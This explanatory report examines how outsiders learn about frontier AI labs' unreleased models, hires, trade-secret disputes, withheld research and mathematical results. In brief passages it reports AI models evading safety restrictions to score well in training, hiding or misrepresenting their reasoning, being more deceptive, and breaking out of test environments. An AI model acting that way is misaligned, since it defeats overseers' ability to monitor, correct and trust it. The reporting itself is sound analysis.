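The report was more informative than most product traces because it included a reason. A user who found gpt-6.2-astra on a usage page five weeks later could see that OpenAI had moved past 6.1, but not why. However, Jain's statement contained no measurements, so outsiders could not tell how much more deceptive the model was than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still selling.

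Unnamed employees can say things a company would not. Mills' Axios report of November 2026 used such sources to describe models that staff considered too dangerous to release. According to a summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the sources also said that some models had learned to get high scores in training by evading safety restrictions, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some employees feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. The Axios report is much stronger evidence than an anonymous post, but it does not show how common these views are inside the companies, because worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter.

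### The Fable 5.1 rumour

On 18 August 2026, people on X began to speculate that Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5, probably Fable 5.1, on some customers' accounts, and took this as a sign that a release was near. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 14 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained restricted to vetted partners.

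Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how rumours about upcoming models spread. A rumour might start with "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers that Axios considers reliable. Kim Isenberg, who posts as "Chubby" to more than 130,000 followers, quickly picks it up. A writer, investor or company founder then adds some speculation, and soon thousands of people are discussing it. By then a reader may have seen the claim from ten accounts, but because they all got it from the first one, the repetition adds no evidence to the original post.

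Employees sometimes add to the speculation. After an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, people tried to guess the release date of Astra, some of them using numerology.

Rumours about Fable 5.1 started weeks before 18 August. CometAPI (2026), a vendor's blog, collected claims from late July, and AInauten's *Anthropic Fable 5.1 Enters Beta for August 2026 Release* (2026) passed on another. Now that the model is public, most of these claims can be checked.

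| Claim | First made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 will cost the same as Fable 5 | 26 July | The base price stayed the same, but reusing stored input became 75% cheaper |
| It will focus on long tasks | 26 July | Anthropic promoted it for tasks that take hours or days |
| The model is ready, and Anthropic is timing its release against OpenAI's next big launch | about 26 July | OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1 came out; Anthropic's motive is unknown |
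| It will come out in August | late July | It came out on 1 September |
| It is already out | late July or early August | False |
| Some accounts are testing it | 18 August | Unconfirmed, but plausible given the release 14 days later |

The prices come from *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.1 і Mythos 5.1*, an article on the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua. Anthropic estimated that cheaper stored input would cut the cost of typical tasks by about 25%, and of some AI agent work by up to 45%. The rumour was therefore right about the list price but would have misled a customer planning a budget.

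The August date was wrong by one day, which is good for a forecast made five weeks ahead. The articles that treated the launch as past were worse. Their writers had apparently read that a model was due in August and reported that it had already launched. Anyone who dated Fable 5.1 from those articles would have put it several weeks too early.

### How accurate leakers are

Axios calls the rumour mill "noisy and sometimes wrong" but gives no count of any leaker's hits and misses. Coverage of these rumours does not draw on a systematic score, if one exists. A fair score would need a dated copy of every claim, including deleted ones, and a rule set in advance for what counts as correct. Without that rule, a leaker who predicted Fable 5.5 for early November could count any Anthropic release as a success.

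Without such a record, people rely on memory, which favours the hits. When a model comes out, the leaker reposts the old prediction and followers praise it. When nothing happens, there is no particular day on which anyone would go back and check. Suppose that a share $a$ of a leaker's claims are true, and that followers remember a share $h$ of the true ones and a share $m$ of the false ones. The accuracy they remember is

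$$\frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)m}$$

If 40% of a leaker's claims are true, and followers remember 90% of the true claims but only 30% of the false ones, the leaker seems to them to be right 67% of the time.

Frequent releases also make it easy to be right by luck. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Someone who picked a random day between the first and last of these dates and predicted a major Anthropic release within two weeks would have been right at least 27% of the time. A 30-day window raises that to at least 53%. A leaker deserves credit for beating these rates, or for correctly giving details that a guesser would miss, such as the name gpt-6.2-astra.

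The few rumours described here also cannot be used to estimate how often rumours are accurate, because the press covered them for being unusually interesting or for coming true.

### Names, dates and capabilities

Model names leak easily because they have to go into menus, billing records, cloud catalogues and web pages before a launch, and hundreds of people outside the research team may handle them there. Recognising a new name also takes no expertise.

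Rumoured launch windows are fairly reliable for a similar reason. Companies test a nearly finished model with customers shortly before release, and the Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra rumours appeared 14 and 15 days before release. But this also means the warning comes late. If staff use a model for 105 days before the public gets it, as with Mythos Preview and Fable 5, a trace two weeks before launch appears on day 91 of that use.

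A leaked plan can also be correct and then go out of date. Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by usage, but in July it announced that the more expensive plans would keep the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had leaked the original plan would have been wrong about the outcome even though the plan was genuine.

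Capability is much harder to judge. Even though Anthropic wrote the Mythos draft, the passages Nolan quotes contain only general claims. Enthusiasts shared videos and animations that they attributed to Fable 5.5, but nobody independent had checked which model made them, and people post their best results. Impressions of cost are no more reliable. Some Codex users thought GPT-6 Astra was using up their allowance faster than before, and IT Home speculated that the hidden test might be the cause. But when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI charged 20% less per token (the unit of text it bills for) than for the old model. By the company's own figures, the new model also did better on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

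Leaks reveal the least about training methods. A method can stay within the research team because the billing system and website don't need to mention it. The Claude Code leak exposed real engineering, but only in the software around the model. In mid-August, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggested that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a "Mythos 3". Part of this fits the training dates of Anthropic's Model 2 and Model 3, which became public in November, but the dates alone cannot show whether Model 2 helped to train Model 3.

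## Hires and departures

News about people usually reaches the public faster than news about models. Researchers often announce their own moves, and colleagues at their old and new companies know about them at once.

Meta set up a new AI division in the summer of 2025 and recruited heavily from its rivals. Ngo (2025), in *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*, names Trapit Bansal among the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta, along with three people who had helped to open OpenAI's Zurich office. On 28 June, after the first reports of these moves, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff on the company's internal chat system that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". WIRED obtained the message. According to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, Chen also told staff that OpenAI was changing its pay and that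 its leaders were talking "around the clock" to people with offers.

By Wednesday 2 July, Fortune (2025) had summarised an internal memo in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company had hired 11 researchers from other labs. Within days of Chen's message, outsiders therefore knew about the departures, OpenAI's private reaction and Meta's list of hires.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two famous researchers. Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Axios covered both moves the following week in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

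Nobody has published the dates when Shazeer and Jumper accepted their new jobs, so the exact disclosure lag is unknown. But the public heard that they were leaving before they had left. By contrast, Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for 30 days before a leak revealed it.

Hires and departures become public this quickly mainly when the person is well known. By OpenAI's count, about 400 former Apple employees have joined the company, and hardly any of them made the news individually.

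### Reading a lab's plans from its hires

A hire is most informative when the company also describes the job. In May 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic, where Fortune (2026) reported that he would start a team to speed up pretraining research with Claude. He had recently let an AI system experiment with training code on its own, and said it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Outsiders could infer that Anthropic was investing in automated AI research, but not how well it was going. METR published an independent estimate of the effect in November, 170 days after Fortune's article.

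The same thing happened a few weeks later at OpenAI. Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she had co-founded, because she wanted a more focused position. Within days, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, the news site The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Her announcement had not hinted at that work.

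Without a job description, outsiders have to guess what a recruit will work on from the person's career. In 2025, Semafor concluded from the résumés of Meta's recruits that the company was working on reasoning models that handle speech and images. It also expected Meta to put more AI into devices such as its glasses, because one recruit, Pei Sun, had built perception software for Waymo's self-driving cars. These guesses were sensible but safe, since every leading lab wanted reasoning models of that kind in 2025 and Meta was already selling the glasses. Résumés can also mislead, because people who change employers often change subjects too.

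Researchers' choices may also show which lab they expect to lead. Shazeer and Jumper had seen Google's work from the inside, and both left. But Axios lists other things top researchers weigh, including access to computing power and trust in the leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, so their stock could rise more than Google's. These other possible motives make the two moves weak evidence that Google had fallen behind.

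### What the new employer learns

When a researcher changes jobs, the public learns of the move, but the new employer gains expertise that is mostly absent from papers and code. Axios describes the most coveted researchers as bringing judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists.

Knowledge of failures is especially valuable because labs rarely publish them. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to fix an unstable training run, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If $n$ options remain and the lab tries them in random order, it needs on average

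$$\frac{n+1}{2}$$

tests to find the right one. With ten options that is 5.5 months. A new colleague who has already seen six of the wrong ones fail elsewhere reduces the options to four and the average to 2.5 months. One conversation has saved three months, and an outsider would see only that the lab's next model came out a little sooner.

Nobody has measured how much know-how moves between labs through hiring. What employers pay for new hires gives a rough idea of how much they value it. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai, although that sum also paid for their future work. A newcomer's knowledge is also limited, because one person has seen only part of a large project and methods go out of date.

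Still, rival labs probably learn more from staff moves than the public does. Some of Meta's prized recruits soon left, several for OpenAI, and could take with them what they had seen at Meta. Like the steel producers that von Hippel studied in the 1980s, rivals may therefore know a good deal about each other's work that officials and journalists do not. This knowledge also helps them reproduce each other's methods.

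### What the law allows

Most of the leading American labs are in or around San Francisco, where state law makes it easy to change employers. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor. Its business code voids contracts that restrain anyone from practising a lawful profession or trade, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and start at a rival within days. California courts have also refused to block a move merely because the new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets.

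Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still protect the old employer after an employee leaves. Trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A list of failed experiments can qualify as a trade secret, but a lab that avoids running those experiments leaves little evidence of how it knew they would fail.

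These rules restrain public disclosure more than private disclosure. A former employee who posts a training method online reveals themselves as the source, but one who steers a new colleague away from a bad idea will probably never face a complaint. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after press reports. Silence from people who left before then was therefore poor evidence that they had no criticisms.

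### Apple's suit against OpenAI

In the largest current dispute over such moves, which concerns consumer devices, Apple sued OpenAI and its device subsidiary, io Products, on 10 July 2026. The suit also names OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, and an engineer, Chang Liu, both formerly of Apple. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) quotes the complaint's central charge, a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level". Apple alleges that staff downloaded files about unannounced products before leaving, and that people already at OpenAI coached applicants on what to bring and how to get past Apple's security checks. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and accuses Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft.

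Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California. But if they took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, he said, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it rests on speculation (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*). By mid-October, Judge Edward Davila had ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides, scripts and technical presentations from its recruitment of former Apple staff. He refused, for the time being, to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research on batteries, power management and metal finishes (Infobae, 2026, *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación*).

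At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* also reports OpenAI's claim that an employee who returned to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets this way.

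OpenAI countersued on 27 November, and the trial should begin on 19 July 2027. As *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) noted the day after the countersuit, neither company has proved its claims of theft in court.

Such a lawsuit can reveal hidden transfers, but slowly. According to Infobae, a forensic expert hired by Apple concluded that in March 2026 Liu had used a file containing Apple's secrets. OpenAI's expert interpreted the evidence differently. The press reported the finding in October, about seven months after the alleged use. Most of the evidence goes to the opposing company's lawyers, and the public sees only what enters the open court record.

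AI labs have also sued over the secrets behind their models. In 2025, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential data after accepting a job at OpenAI (NDTV, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI*).

### Departures as evidence of a hidden breakthrough

When a senior researcher leaves suddenly, some outsiders suspect that the lab has made an alarming discovery. A departure is weaker evidence of this if senior people often leave for other reasons.

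Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a lab is hiding a major breakthrough. If it is, the chance that a senior researcher leaves within six months is 60%. If it is not, the chance is 50%, because senior researchers leave often. These numbers are invented. When a senior researcher does leave, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a breakthrough as

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.030}{0.505} \approx 5.9\%$$

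The departure has raised the probability by less than one percentage point, because the ratio of 60% to 50% is only 1.2. The same formula can be used to calculate how other observations would change the probability.

| What outsiders see in six months | Chance if there is a breakthrough | Chance if there is none | New probability of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No senior researcher leaves | 40% | 50% | 4% |
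| At least one leaves | 60% | 50% | 6% |
| Three leave one team and give the same specific warning | 10% | 1% | 34% |

The 50% figure is plausible. Four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab left within a year. Barret Zoph, another prominent researcher, left OpenAI for the second time around when Shazeer and Jumper made their moves, and Axios found no explanation. The 60% figure is harder to defend, because a breakthrough might persuade people to stay. Few researchers would want to miss the most important project of their careers, or leave just before their shares rose in value. If a breakthrough makes departures less likely, seeing one should lower the observer's estimate.

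Several exits from one team are stronger evidence than a single exit, but not in proportion to their number. Colleagues often follow a friend or manager to a new company, so the second and third departures may add little evidence to the first. Even if three exits were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, they would raise the probability only from 5% to about 8%. The probability for the team in the table reaches 34% mainly because its members give the same specific warning, which would be rare if nothing were wrong.

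A departing employee's stated reason is most useful when others can check it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team the same week. His complaint was good evidence of how the company divided its resources, but not of a secret discovery.

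A warning is more credible when the speaker is willing to give up money to make it, because that is evidence of sincerity. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement to stay silent, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Sincere people can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was just months away, but it did not arrive in that time.

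### What Sutskever had seen

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, voted for the dismissal but said three days later that he regretted his part in it. Altman returned to the company within a week of his dismissal.

The first press reports about the Q* project appeared in the same week and linked the crisis to a letter in which researchers had supposedly warned the board about a dangerous discovery. "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke online, though many people meant it seriously. People asked it again when Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024, the same day Leike resigned.

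Later evidence suggests that the dispute was about Altman's conduct. In March 2024, 112 days after the dismissal, OpenAI published only a summary of a review it had commissioned from an outside law firm. The firm had found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders had some reason to doubt the review because OpenAI had commissioned it and withheld the full report. Stronger evidence came in late 2025, when Sutskever's sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk became public. Sutskever testified that he had sent board members a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other, and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

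The speculation was partly right if Q* led to o1, since OpenAI would then have had an important unreleased method in November 2023. But most of what outsiders knew about the method came from the reports on Q*. The boardroom crisis added almost nothing, since a dispute over Altman's honesty could have broken out with or without a new method. Anyone who inferred a breakthrough from his dismissal would have been right only by luck. The main participant's own explanation took about two years to come out.

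### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

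His resignation had some of the features that make a warning more credible. He gave detailed reasons, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether, so he was not promoting a new employer. He also gave up money. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. However, he kept his OpenAI shares, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

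But Coxon did not claim to have found a hidden danger. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared competition would lead it to cut corners. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he acknowledged revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. He attributed the huge reaction to timing, because AI models had recently broken out of test environments at both companies.

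Replies from people still working at Anthropic were more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Outsiders can rarely tell from a resignation whether the remaining staff share the concern, because people who leave may hold unusual views.

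Both men were describing what they expected from future systems. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger clarifying that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about what self-improvement could lead to. The concern was not new. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked for ways to slow automated AI development. Observers who had taken that letter seriously had little reason to change their estimates because one more researcher shared its concerns.

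A press briefing on the same day revealed more about which models existed than Coxon's posts did. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, 11 days earlier, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Coxon had worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and his resignation was one of the most widely read in the industry's history, but the public learned of Anthropic's Model 2 and Model 3 only from METR's report, 58 days later.

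## Papers, embargoes and methods that are never published

A preprint is a paper that researchers post on a public server before other scientists have formally reviewed it. Review can take months, so people in machine learning mostly read preprints. For years these papers were the main way outsiders learned about the leading labs' work, because the researchers who had done it explained it in enough detail for others to repeat it. Leaks and staff moves rarely give the public that much detail.

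Google's 2017 transformer paper described the network's layout and training settings, and reported that the larger version took three and a half days to train on eight chips. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the same design a year later. OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020, when its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the amount of training text.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, contained many test scores but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data, training method and the computing power used. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. One chart showed that the company had forecast how well the finished model would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Rivals learned from it that such forecasts worked at this scale.

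Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure this kind of openness with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They give each company one point for each of 100 criteria it meets, such as disclosing the sources of its training data, the computing power it used, its risk tests and how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, since that edition had new criteria and covered several companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened to their models after release.

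### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former Google DeepMind research scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published at all. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

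ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked publication of papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or made Gemini look worse than its competitors. DeepMind reportedly also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

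The reply and the complaint can both be true, because a count of papers doesn't show which ones are missing. Outsiders also can't tell which papers were embargoed. If they date a discovery by its publication, they will be at least six months late for some of DeepMind's papers and perhaps only weeks late for others. The blocked comparisons can mislead them too, because if DeepMind publishes the comparisons in which Gemini does better and holds back those in which it does worse, its papers will make Gemini look better than it is.

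An embargo may also hide work less effectively from rivals than from the public. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some DeepMind researchers left directly because of the restrictions. They could take what they knew to a competitor while the paper was still waiting for approval. A few strong labs still publish their methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025.

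### What insiders may have known before Chinchilla

A DeepMind result from 2022 illustrates what a delay in publication can cost outsiders. Every lab that trains a language model has to divide a limited amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training text. If $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text, the computation required is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

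so a lab that doubles the size of the model can afford only half as much text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had published a rule that favoured size. A lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that, as computing power grows, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. At the scales DeepMind studied, this worked out at about 20 tokens per parameter. To confirm the result, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla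 did better on nearly every test.

DeepMind published the result on 29 March 2022. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has said that Anthropic and OpenAI already knew it. This is plausible, since both labs faced the same question and had enough chips to run the experiments. But it is one person's account, and the models those companies had publicly described do not confirm it. In December 2021, Anthropic published work on a 52-billion-parameter model trained on about 400 billion tokens of text, or fewer than eight tokens per parameter. That is weak evidence against Shlegeris's claim, because Anthropic may have made the discovery after planning that model.

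Outsiders who didn't know the result wasted computing power. On 11 March 2022, 18 days before DeepMind published its paper, an international group of academics began training BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, on a French supercomputer. They trained it on only about two tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, they would have made better use of the same machine by training a much smaller model on much more text. If Shlegeris is right, researchers at three companies already knew this.

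### Results from models that nobody outside can use

Labs now publish the results of unreleased models more readily than the methods used to make them. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, it did not disclose the model's architecture or the cost per problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems.

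Such announcements can also tell outsiders about a model before they can use it. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems that had been open for years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company attributing the results to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". The company added that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for its existing Sol model.

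OpenAI started training its next internal model on 28 August. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 21 September, credited the model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI did not list the other problems, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim.

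The papers came 15 days later, on 6 October. OpenAI put 722 manuscripts in a public repository, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published what it judged significant. The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems, but this is not a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it found dull.

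OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. If OpenAI's account is accurate, these details are good evidence that the model needs little computation and little human guidance on such problems. Some of the most striking results were exceptions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two that did not follow the standard procedure, including one on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people had edited.

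An independent panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked AI developers to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts, and gave only an average and estimates for the computing power. The release also did not explain how OpenAI had trained a model to solve these problems.

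Outsiders could at least check the mathematics. By 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI had revised 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three others because of a sign error, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results also had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Human readers have to check the rest, which may take months or years.

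### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, described an attempt by an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a simple known set, lie on a single line. These zeros are the points where the function equals zero, and they determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros outside the known set lie on the line, up from 41.6%. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

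A full proof followed 102 days later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on his website. He wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising approach, but that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dates the discovery to late on 15 November, which gives a disclosure lag of five days. A timeline compiled by Claude and described in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) begins on 6 October, 45 days before the announcement.

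The wait apparently had a commercial or legal cause. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Alpöge announced the proof the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he called the timing "horrible" and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect". He did not explain the constraint, and he rejected any cynical reading of it.

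Outsiders verified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies that the hypothesis is correctly stated and proved. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that his final theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, so he had not proved something easier by mistake. Several proof-checking programs written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one such program would be unlikely to recur in the others.

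The statement covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a proof of the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis. No human fully understood the argument when it came out, and in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

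The proof is unusually strong evidence that Anthropic has a model capable of helping to prove a result that no human had proved in 167 years. Anyone with a computer can check a Lean proof, whereas benchmark scores require trust in whoever ran the test. The proof does not show how much of the work Alpöge did, how many attempts failed or how much computing power Claude used, and his note did not identify the version of Claude. Model 4 is a reasonable guess because the first entry in the timeline falls shortly after Anthropic's staff got access to it in late September, but Alpöge could have used another internal version.

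### Pachocki's figures

On 22 November, two days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay about pretraining, the stage labs say least about. The essay gives scores for OpenAI's base models, which are the models before post-training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, labs usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets.

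The scores measure how well each model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. For a text of $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$, the log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss $L$ of 0. $e^{-L}$ is easier to interpret, because it is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code.

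| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the score falls, and that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. His chart also corrected the outside view of OpenAI's recent history. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining started to improve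 again with GPT-5.3, and the scores fell steeply in 2026. Someone who had only used the released models could see them improving, but not which stage of training was responsible.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. He adds that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The essay contains no figures that would let outsiders check this split. It also omits the models' sizes, the training data and the techniques that lowered the scores.

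The numbers have technical weaknesses too. They don't reflect post-training, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in ability. They also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them gets a worse score for the same quality of prediction. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

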